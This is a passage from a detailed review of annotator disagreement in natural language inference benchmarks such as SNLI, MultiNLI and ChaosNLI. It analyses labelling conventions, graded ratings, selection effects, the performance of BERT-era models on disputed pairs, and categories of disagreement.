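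These percentages are impressive for such varied text, but they are weak evidence about reference. They combine all three labels, and Williams and colleagues published no kappa for each label, so the estimate above cannot be repeated for MultiNLI. Disputes between neutral and contradiction could have become more common, and disputes between neutral and entailment rarer, without changing the totals. Matching SNLI is also limited reassurance, because about 42% of the checked pairs in SNLI had at least one dissenting vote.

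Reference may also have caused so little trouble because many MultiNLI hypotheses refer back to their premises. A premise about 8 million in relief for emergency housing has a hypothesis that begins "The 8 million dollars", and one about the Boston Center controller has a hypothesis about "The Boston Center controller". SNLI's hypotheses more often introduce their people afresh, as "a man" or "some men". Pronouns occur in 68% of MultiNLI's development pairs and 34% of SNLI's, though this is only indirect evidence because the count includes pronouns in the premises. Still, someone writing about another person's sentence will naturally use words like "the", "it" and "they". Where these words link the two sentences, annotators do not need a convention to tell them that both concern the same thing.

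### Five votes for one convention

Williams and colleagues inferred from their agreement figures that their annotators "agreed on a single task definition" and applied it consistently across genres. This inference is reasonable, at least for the pairs on which the votes matched, but it does not imply that the two sentences alone determine the label.

The pair with the race car and the lonely road shows why that step can fail. All five annotators labeled it a contradiction, so its entropy is zero and it is as clear as a pair can be by the usual measures. But Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that the label would likely be neutral without the same-situation rule.

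All five people might have chosen the same label because the sentences alone settle it, or because the sentences leave it open and everyone filled the gap in the same way. Since they all worked from instructions about a single photo, the votes are not enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would have to collect labels for the same sentences under different instructions.

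Kalouli and colleagues have come closest to such a test so far, in a small experiment that gave three teams of students the same pairs but varied the guidelines. The team without guidelines agreed much less often than the team with SNLI's wording, which is rough evidence that much of the agreement comes from the instructions rather than the sentences. Kalouli and colleagues also thought that SNLI's wording left much room for interpretation.

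High scores by programs raise the same problem. The best test-set result listed on the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* page is 93.1%, from a program published in 2021. Individual annotators matched the gold label only 89.0% of the time, even though their own votes helped decide it. A program trained on SNLI can learn the convention about photos from half a million labelled examples, although clues in the hypothesis alone may account for some of its score. A program without that training, given only the two sentences and the usual label definitions, would have to guess the convention. If it applied the open-reference rule and answered "neutral" to the race car pair, the answer would count as an error.

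## Graded ratings of likelihood in place of three labels

An annotator might label the race car pair neutral because of the open-reference rule or because of a strict plausibility threshold. A rating on a sliding scale records how likely the annotator thinks the hypothesis is. If enough people rate the same pair, the ratings also show whether they cluster around one answer or two.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected graded likelihood ratings for 500 pairs, 100 from each of five datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, the second RTE challenge, JOCI and the DNC. JOCI has computer-generated hypotheses that call for common sense. The DNC mostly pairs naturally occurring sentences with template-made hypotheses to test specific points of language, such as what a verb implies.

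Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk rated each pair with a slider. The far left meant the hypothesis was definitely false, the far right meant it was definitely true, and the centre meant it was consistent with the premise but not necessarily true. The instructions were to assume the first sentence was true and judge how likely it was that the second "is also true, describes the same scenario, or expresses the same opinion".

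This wording mentions a shared scenario without telling raters to assume one, so two raters can both follow the instructions and still disagree about the boat pair. A rater who asks whether the second sentence describes the same scenario will move the slider far to the left, while one who asks whether it is also true will leave it nearer the middle. The worked examples don't have this problem because they begin with "A woman" on a beach and continue with "The woman", so both sentences are clearly about the same woman.

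The middle of the scale is ambiguous too. In one example, the hypothesis is that the woman has brown hair, and the slider is in the centre because the premise doesn't mention her hair. If the hypothesis had been that she has red hair, a rater judging likelihood would have moved the slider left, while a rater judging only what the premise establishes would have kept it in the centre.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 of their 509 workers whose ratings bore little relation to other people's, and 37 more who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings. They then dropped any pair with fewer than 15 remaining ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Some people push a slider to its ends and others barely move it, so they rescaled each worker's ratings within every batch of 20 pairs to the same average and spread.

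### One cluster of answers or two

If a pair has one true answer and people miss it by random amounts, their ratings should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this for each pair as follows:

1. Set aside ten of the ratings at random.
2. Fit one bell curve to the rest, of which there were 29 on average.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the same ratings, and let the fitting procedure choose how many it needs. It may choose one.
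4. Compare how much probability each version gives to the ten ratings set aside.

They averaged the results over ten random splits. The last step guards against overinterpreting a few odd ratings, because a second curve that fits only chance patterns in the sample will predict new ratings badly.

One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs (about 100), a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and third curves of that size were rare. The mixtures seldom predicted the held-out ratings worse than the single curve did, so most of the second clusters were not due to chance in sampling.

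The test shows that the shape of the disagreement is repeatable, but not that each cluster represents a different interpretation. Ratings that pile up at one end of a slider and trail off towards the middle do not follow a bell curve, so two bell curves could fit them better than one even if everyone understood the sentence pair in the same way. Two clusters would also pass the test if a quarter of raters made the same mistake in reading the pair.

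Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's examples are more persuasive than the count. In an SNLI pair with two clear clusters, raters seemed to disagree about whether two descriptions could refer to the same scenario. This is the question of reference again, and it arose even though the instructions mentioned the same scenario. In two pairs from the DNC, raters disagreed about the meaning of words, specifically whether swatting something has to be forceful and whether confessing that something happened means that it did.

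In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, Gantt, Kane and White (2020) questioned how deep such differences are. They plotted workers' raw ratings of one batch of 20 pairs from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data and found that the workers had used the slider in very different ways. Rescaling the ratings removes differences in average and spread, but not every difference in how workers use the slider.

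To find out whether annotators differ in habit or in interpretation, Gantt and colleagues used two other datasets, which had ten annotations per pair and identified the annotators. They trained one model that adjusted for each annotator's general habits, such as a lean towards neutral, and another that also allowed the way premise and hypothesis are related to vary by annotator. The first model predicted answers better than a model without annotator information, but the second did no better than the first, so they concluded that the differences "may not be particularly deep".

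However, their sentences were unsuited to testing disputes about reference. A typical pair was "Someone knew that something happened" and "That thing happened", where it is clear what "that thing" refers to. Also, a difference can be shallow in their sense and still change labels, because in their model a strict plausibility threshold would look roughly like a personal lean from contradiction towards neutral.

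### More context, more disagreement

One would expect raters to disagree less once they know more about the situation. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by replacing one word with a related one, such as an opposite or another member of the same category. They collected ratings at three levels of context. The last column of the table shows how much the log likelihood of held-out ratings improves when the model can use several curves.

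| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Gain from extra curves |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Disagreement increased with context. The judgment for one pair depended on how "boating" related to "picnicking". Without context, raters mostly agreed that one might or might not accompany the other. When they read a paragraph about boating on a canal, which focused on how people used the water, they split into a larger group near "false" and a smaller one near "undetermined". Perhaps the larger group assumed the paragraph described everything people did there, while the smaller group thought a canal with boats could also have picnickers.

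Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggested that people rely on shared defaults when they have little context. Given only two words, for instance, people probably assume that both refer to the same thing or event. With more text, they can speculate more about what the writer meant, and they do so in different ways.

The researchers called this part of their study exploratory because long paragraphs are also more tiring to read. They argued that inattention would scatter the ratings without producing separate clusters. This is a fair defence of the increase in disagreement from words to sentences. From sentences to paragraphs, however, only the variance clearly rose, so fatigue could explain that increase. The experiment is stronger evidence that context does not automatically resolve disagreement than that context causes it.

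### A comparison with a model of 2019

Language models already produce a probability for each label, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether these probabilities matched the way people divide. They used BERT, then among the best models available, and trained a copy on each dataset. They turned the slider ratings into labels by cutting the scale into equal thirds, and kept the 289 pairs for which the original label, the new raters' most common label and BERT's prediction were the same. Even on these favourable pairs, BERT's probabilities matched the raters' votes poorly. The mismatch, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.37, compared with the 0.03 expected if the votes had been random draws from BERT's probabilities. On SNLI, BERT usually put nearly all its probability on one label, whether or not people agreed.

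This finding concerns a 2019 model trained on single labels and does not show how current models behave. BERT's answers differed from SNLI's official label on 11 of the 100 SNLI pairs, and the accuracy figures imply that on 7 of those 11 it gave the answer most common among the new raters. For MultiNLI, it did so on about 6 of the 18 pairs where it differed from the official label. These numbers are small and depend on where the slider is divided into labels, but some of BERT's "errors" were evidently answers that many people would have given.

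### Looking for the plausibility threshold

In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019), Chen, Jiang and colleagues wanted a single probability for each pair, whereas Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know how people differ from each other. Workers re-rated 61,597 SNLI pairs, about 12% of the corpus, by estimating how likely the situation in the hypothesis was, given the premise. They used a slider with 10,000 steps that gave finer control near 0% and 100%, where people are most sensitive to small differences. The forty workers first had to pass a test with questions such as the chance of a tossed coin landing heads. Two workers rated each pair, and a third was added if their ratings differed by more than 2,000 steps. The published score is the average of the ratings.

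The average score was 93% for SNLI's entailments, 42% for neutral pairs and 2% for contradictions. The averages are in the expected order, but neutral pairs ranged across nearly the whole scale. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", the neutral hypothesis "A man performs a song" scored 95%, while "A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium" scored 0.6%. One SNLI contradiction scored 50%. In its premise, one wrestler cries while another, in blue, celebrates, and the hypothesis is that the wrestler in blue is undefeated.

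No single value of the plausibility threshold *c* reproduces these labels. A threshold below 0.6% would keep the anthem neutral but also make the wrestler pair neutral. A threshold of 50% would make the wrestler pair a contradiction, along with three of the five hypotheses about the singer.

One can estimate a threshold from people's use of the scale. The researchers behind *NOPE* (2021), a corpus for studying what sentences presuppose, collected continuous ratings and converted them into the three labels. They worked out separate cut-offs for each participant from filler pairs whose answers were meant to be obvious. On average, a rating below 5.4% counted as a contradiction and one above 93.5% as an entailment. Applied to the singer, these cut-offs change two of SNLI's five neutral labels:

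| Hypothesis | Average rating | Label with the average cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% | Entailment |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% | Neutral |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% | Neutral |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% | Neutral |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% | Contradiction |

The comparison is rough because the two projects used different sliders and different people. The cut-offs also come from obvious pairs, so they show where people rate clear contradictions. People may use a different threshold when deciding whether a doubtful hypothesis is unlikely enough to call false.

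A scale with words instead of numbers avoids part of this problem. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016), which introduced JOCI, Zhang, Rudinger and colleagues had workers rate 2,976 SNLI pairs as very likely, likely, plausible, technically possible or impossible. Workers mostly rated neutral pairs as plausible and tended to rate contradictions as either impossible or technically possible. A rating of "technically possible" is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold of zero for contradiction. Workers judged how likely the hypothesis was to be true during or shortly after the events of the premise. Zhang and colleagues set this limit because otherwise most sentences are plausible "in some imaginary world". They did not require the two sentences to be about the same people, so "technically possible" could also mean that the hypothesis might be true of someone else.

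The anthem pair suggests that the problem is not only the choice of *c*. Given a caption about a singer, it is unlikely that the scene shows a man singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, but only because the hypothesis adds so much detail. Nothing in the caption counts against it. The hypothesis that a man is asleep on his couch, which scored 0%, is unlikely because the premise has him lying on rocks outdoors. Chen and colleagues cite an older proposal that a premise entails a hypothesis, in a probabilistic sense, when it makes the hypothesis more likely. By the same logic, a contradiction would need a premise that makes the hypothesis *less* likely. The caption about the singer makes the anthem more likely, so neutral is a sensible label despite the 0.6%. The threshold scheme leaves out this comparison and is too simple for such pairs.

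Some of the overlap has simpler explanations. Most of the re-rated pairs came from SNLI's training set, where usually only the writer had chosen a label, and the wrestler pair may be a poor attempt at a contradiction. The ratings are also noisy. When Chen and colleagues collected new ratings for the development pairs from the same pool of workers, averages of three new ratings correlated at 0.70 with the original scores.

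### Two kinds of neutral

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, attributed the spread of neutral scores to the label itself, which they argued covers two situations. A pair is a *true neutral* if the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and a *conflicting neutral* if there are strong reasons for both. Their example of a conflicting neutral is an SNLI pair about whether two people embracing face the same way. They face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one is hugging the other from behind. SNLI gave this pair no gold label, but Nighojkar and colleagues would label it neutral.

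Averaging ratings from a slider with neutral in the middle can make disagreement look like agreement on neutral. If one person answers 0% and another 100%, the average of three ratings falls between 33% and 67%, whatever the third person answers. Three people who each choose 50% also produce an average in that range. Chen and colleagues published only the averages, so readers cannot tell which happened. This objection seems right, and it applies to any dataset that releases only mean ratings.

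Nighojkar and colleagues also redrew the scores on an ordinary linear scale and found that many neutral pairs bunched near zero. They took this as a sign that workers did not know where to put neutral pairs. Two of their examples had identical SNLI votes, four for neutral and one for contradiction. The hypothesis that a boy in a paddling pool is cooling off during the summer scored 0.89, and the hypothesis that a singer in a leather jacket is on *American Idol* scored 0.01. But the workers were asked to estimate likelihood, and these estimates are reasonable, since most children in paddling pools are there in summer and few singers in leather jackets are on *American Idol*. Scores would also bunch near zero if many neutral hypotheses add an improbable detail, so the bunching is weak evidence of confusion, though it does show that likelihood and neutrality are different things to measure.

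Gantt and colleagues had also questioned whether the three labels lie on a single scale. If they did, annotators who overused neutral should also have leaned towards either entailment or contradiction, but they did not. This evidence is modest, since anyone who chooses one label more often must choose the others less.

To test their distinction, Nighojkar and colleagues used the votes in SNLI and MultiNLI to divide pairs into four classes in several ways, then trained five language models to predict the classes. One version put every pair with low agreement into a single class called disagreement. Others split one of the three labels into a high-agreement and a low-agreement class. The models did worst on the version with the disagreement class, whatever the cut-off for agreement. But splitting entailment or contradiction also gave better results than using a disagreement class, so the finding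 is stronger evidence against grouping all disputed pairs together than for two kinds of neutral in particular.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of the distinction. Nighojkar and colleagues defined conflict by the reasons a single annotator might have but measured it by disagreement between annotators, and they acknowledged this gap. A vote of three for neutral and two for entailment counts as conflicting on their measure even though nobody chose contradiction. With only five votes per pair, one careless click can also break unanimity. This is less of a danger in ChaosNLI, a dataset with one hundred labels per pair.

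### Different doubts behind the same rating

Keeping every individual rating would solve the problem of averages, but a single person's rating can also combine two kinds of doubt. Let *q* be how likely the rater thinks it is that both sentences describe the same situation. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the hypothesis if they do and *p*₂ its probability if they do not. The rating should then be

*p* = *q* · *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *p*₂.

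Two raters could both give a rating of 5% to the made-up pair "A woman is waiting at a bus stop" and "A woman is eating soup", but for different reasons. One assumes that both sentences are about the same woman and thinks that 5% of people at bus stops might be eating soup, so *q* is 1 and *p*₁ is 0.05. The other thinks that nobody eats soup at a bus stop, but sees a 5% chance that the second sentence is about a different woman, who would then be eating soup, so *q* is 0.95, *p*₁ is 0 and *p*₂ is 1.

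The two raters would respond differently to a change in the instructions, which could not be predicted from their original ratings. If both were told to apply the same-situation rule, the second rater would drop to zero and the first would stay at 5%. With a strict threshold, the first would then label the pair neutral and the second would label it a contradiction.

Labels and ratings can differ widely, as in one pair that Nighojkar and colleagues took from the re-rated data. The premise describes a woman resting on the ledge of some stone ruins, and the hypothesis is "A man sits on a ledge." Four of SNLI's five annotators chose contradiction and one chose entailment, but the workers who later rated the pair gave the hypothesis an average probability of 0.88. They may have followed the open-reference rule, under which the hypothesis is almost certain because some man is surely sitting on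 a ledge somewhere. Or they may have read too quickly and missed the change from a woman to a man. The difference would be human label variation in the first case and annotation error in the second, and the score is consistent with either.

Some methods collect more than a single rating from each person. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a method in which people mark a range of acceptable values instead of one point, which separates one person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), participants rated their confidence separately, and it was often high for answers near the middle of the scale. Either method might distinguish a rater who is sure that the chance of soup is 5% from one who is torn between two readings. But to learn that the second rater was thinking of another woman, researchers would have to ask for the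 reason or replace the premise with a picture that shows who is there.

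## ChaosNLI: one hundred labels for each pair

Another way to learn more about a disputed pair is to keep the three labels and ask more people. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. They called the result ChaosNLI. (It also covers a third dataset with a different task, choosing the better of two explanations for a short story.)

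### Only pairs with three votes out of five

Nie and colleagues drew on the development sets of the two corpora, which have about 10,000 pairs each. They took only pairs whose gold label had won with three of the five original votes. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, counted the pairs at each level of agreement:

| Original votes for the leading label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
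| Five | 5,479 | 5,759 |
| Four | 2,845 | 2,457 |
| Three | 1,507 | 1,599 |
| No majority | 155 | 185 |

Seven more SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI had only four labels, three of which matched the gold label. ChaosNLI covers about 15% of one development set and 16% of the other. It leaves out the many pairs on which at least four people agreed and the few with no majority, which were probably more disputed than the pairs it includes.

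The selection of pairs strongly affects any figure taken from ChaosNLI. Its SNLI pairs have an average entropy of 0.80 bits, about what a vote of 76 to 24 would give. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. Those pairs averaged 0.31 bits, about what a vote would give if five or six people in a hundred dissented. If the pairs on which four of the five original annotators agreed fall between these two averages, the whole SNLI development set would average roughly 0.4 to 0.5 bits.

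The MultiNLI pairs have an average entropy of 1.07 bits. Votes split between only two labels give at most 1 bit, so annotators must have used all three labels on many of these pairs.

### Instructions and screening

The condensed instructions that Nie and colleagues published had workers decide whether a statement was definitely correct given a context, definitely incorrect, or neither. The only example was an entailment about a guitarist in a band. The instructions did not mention a photograph or a "situation or event", and they did not specify whether the statement had to be about the same people as the context. Workers who felt uncertain were to pick the best category. The instructions also included a warning that an automatic detector would estimate each worker's accuracy and that a low score could lead to disqualification.

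Researchers usually check the quality of labels by measuring agreement, which makes little sense when disagreement is the thing under study. Nie and colleagues instead built a set of clear pairs. They took pairs from the training sets, collected 50 labels for each, and kept those on which more than 95% of people chose the same label. They used the clear pairs in three ways:

1. An entry test of five easy pairs, on which a single mistake excluded the worker.
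2. A training round of 10 to 12 pairs, in which the system showed workers the correct label after each mistake. Anyone below 75% had to stop.
3. Hidden checks during the real work, with a 10% chance that any given pair was a clear one. Workers again saw the correct label after a mistake, and the system blocked those who fell below 75% or missed four in a row.

About 39.9% of workers failed the entry test, and the later checks blocked 14.1%. Average accuracy on the clear pairs levelled off at around 92%. In the end, 1,639 people labelled the SNLI pairs, at a median of 10 seconds per pair, and 1,744 labelled the MultiNLI pairs, at a median of 13 seconds.

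This is a sensible defence against careless clicking, but workers may also have learned an answering rule from it. Suppose a third of the clear pairs were contradictions like the one between the race car and the lonely road. Someone who consistently followed the open-reference rule would call all of those neutral, score at most 67%, and lose the job. A less consistent worker would see a correction after each such answer. Nie and colleagues do not report how many clear pairs were of this kind, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, ChaosNLI probably contains fewer open-reference readings than an unscreened crowd would have produced.

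The pilot gives some idea of how people read SNLI pairs when nobody mentions a photo. If a third of its 100 pairs were contradictions that depended on the same-situation rule, and annotators had split evenly on them, those pairs alone would have added about 0.33 bits to the average, more than the 0.31 bits for the whole pilot. So if the pilot used the same instructions, most annotators seem to have assumed a shared scene without prompting. One in ten may still not have assumed it, since that would add only about 0.16 bits.

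### How often the label changed

The most common new label differed from the old gold label for 24.97% of the SNLI pairs and 31.77% of the MultiNLI pairs. These pairs make up 3.78% and 5.08% of the full development sets. These shares are minimums because they count every pair outside the selection as unchanged.

A change in one label out of four sounds like a serious failure by the original annotators, but the selection alone would produce something close to it. Suppose people in general divide between two labels in shares *p* and *q*, with *p* the larger. A panel of five then votes

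- 3-2 for the more popular label with probability 10*p*³*q*²;
- 3-2 for the less popular label with probability 10*p*²*q*³.

The first result is *p*/*q* times as likely as the second. Since *p* and *q* add up to 1, a pair that enters ChaosNLI on a 3-2 vote has the less popular label as its gold label with probability *q*. For the SNLI pairs, the average split of 76 to 24 predicts that about 24% of labels would change, and 25% did. The calculation is rough, since the splits vary widely around that average and some pairs drew votes for all three labels. But it can explain SNLI's changed labels without assuming that the first annotators were careless or followed a different rule.

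Five votes may not be enough to distinguish a pair with a fairly clear answer from one without a clear answer. Two SNLI pairs had the same original vote, three for entailment and two for neutral, but their new votes were very different. In one, a woman on a bench wears headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The new vote was 93 for neutral and 7 for entailment. In the other, a person glides under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis has the person "falling to safety". The new vote was split 50 to 50.

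The changes also had a direction:

| Label | SNLI, old | SNLI, new | MultiNLI, old | MultiNLI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 486 | 421 | 513 | 741 |
| Neutral | 677 | 813 | 721 | 583 |
| Contradiction | 351 | 280 | 365 | 275 |

Contradictions fell in both corpora, from 716 to 555 in total. One would expect this if some annotators, no longer told to imagine one photo or one situation, had moved to the open-reference rule. Two other differences could also explain the drop. A 3-2 vote understates the lead of the more popular label, so if most disputes between neutral and contradiction lean towards neutral, a larger panel will turn contradictions into neutrals even if no annotator changes rules. The original votes also included one from the person who wrote the hypothesis, who was often trying to contradict the premise, while the new votes include none from writers.

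Reference cannot explain the other large shift, the 228 additional entailments in MultiNLI. In one such pair, a character cocks back a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he was preparing to fire them. Three of the original five annotators chose neutral, but 94 of the new hundred chose entailment, which suggests a loose threshold for entailment. Nie and colleagues suspected that MultiNLI's mixture of genres caused the shift and left the question to later research.

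To test whether the ChaosNLI labels could be reproduced, a separate group of people labeled 200 pairs from each corpus, again with 100 votes per pair. The second group's majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, but matched the old gold label on only 77.5% and 66%. One hundred votes clearly give a more reliable label than five, though two sets of 100 votes still produced different majority labels for about one MultiNLI pair in seven.

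### Two possible gold labels for one pair

One of the disputed MultiNLI pairs has a premise about traditional low-drafted boats that move quietly through the water, "guided by their experienced pilots". The hypothesis is "There is a lack of experienced pilots for these low-drafted craft." Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, gives the votes as 7 for entailment, 45 for neutral and 48 for contradiction. The entropy is

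0.07 × 3.837 + 0.45 × 1.152 + 0.48 × 1.059 = 1.295 bits.

The dispute is probably about the plausibility threshold rather than which boats the hypothesis describes, since "these low-drafted craft" refers back to the boats in the premise. The boats on the water have experienced pilots, but other boats could be idle at the dock because there are too few such pilots. A strict threshold therefore gives neutral. A looser one may give contradiction, since the writer praises the pilots without hinting at a shortage. The seven votes for entailment are harder to defend.

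Now suppose that a benchmark had asked only five people, drawn at random from a population that divides in this way. Contradiction becomes the gold label if at least three of them choose it, which has probability

10 × 0.48³ × 0.52² + 5 × 0.48⁴ × 0.52 + 0.48⁵ ≈ 0.46.

The same sum with 0.45 and 0.55 gives neutral a probability of about 0.41. Entailment reaches three votes about 0.3% of the time, and no label does in the remaining 13% or so of cases. If two such panels both produced a gold label, their labels would differ about half the time.

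In the actual corpora, however, one of the five votes was the writer's. If that vote is fixed and the other four are random, the chances are as follows:

| Gold label | Five random votes | Writer aimed at contradiction | Writer aimed at neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46% | 66% | 28% |
| Neutral | 41% | 24% | 61% |
| No majority | 13% | 10% | 11% |

So for a pair like this one, the gold label depends heavily on what the writer was asked to produce, which a program cannot determine from the two sentences.

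Even with a hundred votes, a lead of 48 to 45 could easily be due to chance. A second panel of one hundred annotators from the same population would put neutral ahead about 36% of the time.

A pair can also have high entropy when few annotators choose neutral. *Chaos NLI* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), the web page that accompanies the data, includes a pair about paying in US dollars at duty-free shops. The pair drew 51 votes for entailment, 46 for contradiction and only 3 for neutral. Its entropy is 1.16 bits, close to that of the pilots pair.

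### Accuracy of earlier models at each level of entropy

Nie and colleagues also trained nine language models of the time, including BERT and its successor RoBERTa, on SNLI and MultiNLI together and tested them on the ChaosNLI pairs from both corpora. They divided the pairs into five roughly equal groups by entropy. Accuracy was around 90% in the group with the lowest entropy (up to 0.66 bits) and fell to around 50% as entropy rose. In the highest group, above about 1.2 bits, most models scored below 60%. Always answering with the most common label would have scored 54% on the SNLI pairs and 46% on the MultiNLI pairs.

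Some of this fall was inevitable. The pilots pair belongs to the highest group, and even a model that read it perfectly could not work out that 48 people chose contradiction and 45 chose neutral. Nie and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining errors on these benchmarks came from pairs with low agreement, and they doubted that trying to improve scores on those pairs was worthwhile.

The best model, the large version of RoBERTa, matched the old gold label from five annotators on 67.4% of the MultiNLI pairs. The second panel of one hundred people matched it on 66% of its sample of 200. On the new labels, the model scored 63.5% and the panel 86%. All nine models did worse on MultiNLI's new labels than on its old ones, perhaps because they had learned the original annotators' habits from the training data. On SNLI, all nine did better on the new labels.

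The models had all been trained on one label per pair, and none matched the distributions of human labels well. On the MultiNLI pairs, giving each label a probability of one third would have matched the human votes more closely than any of the models did, on the measure that Nie and colleagues preferred.

The drop in accuracy also appeared in later models. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) tested larger models that could follow written instructions, and the best of them reached 52% on the 100 examples with the highest entropy. Those models are also out of date, but unstable labels would limit any model's score on such pairs.

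### Negation and quantifiers

If entropy is a property of the pair, it might depend on the form of the sentences. Choi tested whether it depends on small words such as "some", "no" and "most", which change the inferences a sentence supports. "Some dogs bark" stays true when the wider term "animals" replaces "dogs". "No" and "few" reverse the direction, so "No dogs bark" implies that no puppies bark, but not that no animals bark. With "most", neither a wider nor a narrower term is certain to keep the sentence true. People might lose track of which replacements are valid and so disagree more often.

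Choi wrote a program to find such words and ran it on the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. It marked 555 hypotheses as containing at least one. Annotators disagreed more about these hypotheses. In a random draw of one marked and one unmarked hypothesis, the marked one is 28 percentage points more likely to have the higher entropy.

But the program's classes are of little use for predicting disagreement about an individual pair. They explained between 3.3% and 3.6% of the variation in entropy, and a model with 20 features, such as counts of negations and quantifiers in both sentences, explained about 5%. The pilots hypothesis was unmarked because "lack" is not on the program's list, yet annotators split almost evenly over it.

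The difference between the groups is also less certain than it looks. Choi checked 300 hypotheses by hand and estimated that about 11% of the marked ones contained none of the listed words in the relevant sense. In "People hiding in bushes to scare little children", for instance, the program had treated "little" as a quantifier. Random mistakes would only hide part of a real difference. But if the mistakes fell on pairs with unusually high or low entropy, an error rate within the hand check's margin of error could make the difference negligible. Choi had decided beforehand to weaken the claim if this proved possible, and did so.

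The marked and unmarked groups also differ in their mix of corpora, which complicates the comparison. By Choi's counts, nearly nine in ten marked hypotheses came from MultiNLI, compared with 43% of the unmarked ones, and MultiNLI pairs have higher entropy in general. The difference in corpora alone would make the marked group's entropy about 0.12 bits higher. When Choi controlled for the corpus, the remaining difference was about 0.03 bits.

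### Pairs not selected for disagreement

Choi's second study, which supplied the counts of pairs at each level of agreement, repeated the test without limiting it to the pairs selected for ChaosNLI. It used the full SNLI development set and both MultiNLI development sets, nearly 30,000 pairs, leaving out a few dozen with missing votes or duplicate entries. Most of these pairs have only their five original votes, so Choi measured agreement by the size of the majority. Before the analysis, Choi predicted in writing that marked hypotheses would again show less agreement.

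Unanimous pairs had marked hypotheses slightly more often than pairs with a three-vote majority. The difference was 3 percentage points in SNLI, where it could easily be chance, and 4.5 and 5.9 points in the two MultiNLI sets. In the first MultiNLI set, the shares were 35% and 31%. All three differences were well below 10 points, which Choi had set as the smallest difference worth caring about.

The two studies used different measures, so their margins are not directly comparable. Five votes measure agreement much more coarsely than one hundred, but as Choi points out, a coarse measure normally pulls a difference towards zero and does not reverse it. The mixture of corpora may explain part of the reversal. SNLI and MultiNLI had almost identical agreement on their five votes, so combining them could not create a difference as it did in ChaosNLI. The mixture cannot explain the whole reversal,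 because Choi had also found a small difference in the original direction within ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs alone.

The replication does not overturn the first study's main result, that negation and quantifiers explain very little of the disagreement, but it removes the reason to think that they generally increase it. Other patterns in ChaosNLI may also hold only among pairs that had already divided one panel of five annotators. For example, researchers have since coded ChaosNLI pairs for unclear reference, and the rates they found may not apply to the four fifths of each development set on which at least four annotators agreed.

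## The reasons annotators give for their labels

ChaosNLI records how many people chose each label but not why. Jiang and de Marneffe read 450 of its MultiNLI pairs to work out what in each pair could have made annotators disagree. They chose MultiNLI over SNLI because SNLI's captions describe only visual scenes. Their results may therefore not hold for SNLI, whose hypotheses less often refer back to the premise.

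### Ten sources of disagreement

One researcher developed a set of ten categories while coding the first 400 pairs. A second researcher then joined to code 110 more, 50 from ChaosNLI and 60 on which no label had won a majority of the original five votes. They needed no new categories for these pairs.

The two coders, both with graduate training in linguistics, could assign a pair to several categories. Their agreement was 0.69 on a chance-corrected measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets of categories. They then kept only the categories that both had chosen. The table leaves out 11 first-round pairs for which they found no source of disagreement. It counts each remaining pair under every category it belongs to, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

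| Category | What divides annotators | First round (389 pairs) | Second round (110 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic enrichment | An inference that is likely but not certain | 37% | 35% |
| Lexical | What a word means, or how two words are related | 27% | 32% |
| Coreference | Whether both sentences are about the same entities and events | 16% | 19% |
| Accommodating added content | Whether to overlook a small addition in the hypothesis | 13% | 5% |
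| Implicature | Whether to count what a sentence suggests without stating it | 6% | 1% |
| Imperfection | Typing errors and sentence fragments | 5% | 5% |
| Interrogative hypothesis | How to judge a hypothesis that is a question | 4% | 5% |
| Presupposition | Whether to count what the premise takes for granted | 3% | 4% |
| Temporal reference | The time at which the hypothesis has to be true | 2% | 5% |
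| High overlap | Whether repeating the premise's words is enough for entailment | 2% | 2% |

The coreference category covers disputes about the same-situation rule. It was the only category for about 12% of pairs in the first round and 13% in the second, or 16% and 19% when pairs that also had another category are included. Doubts about likelihood were roughly twice as common.

These shares cover disagreements of every kind, including the many between entailment and neutral. For a separate experiment, Jiang and de Marneffe also counted which labels were in dispute. They took the 604 MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI on which the leading label had fewer than 60 of the hundred votes, and treated any label with at least 20 votes as a live option:

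| Labels in dispute | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment and neutral | 291 | 48% |
| Neutral and contradiction | 205 | 34% |
| All three | 76 | 13% |
| Entailment and contradiction | 32 | 5% |

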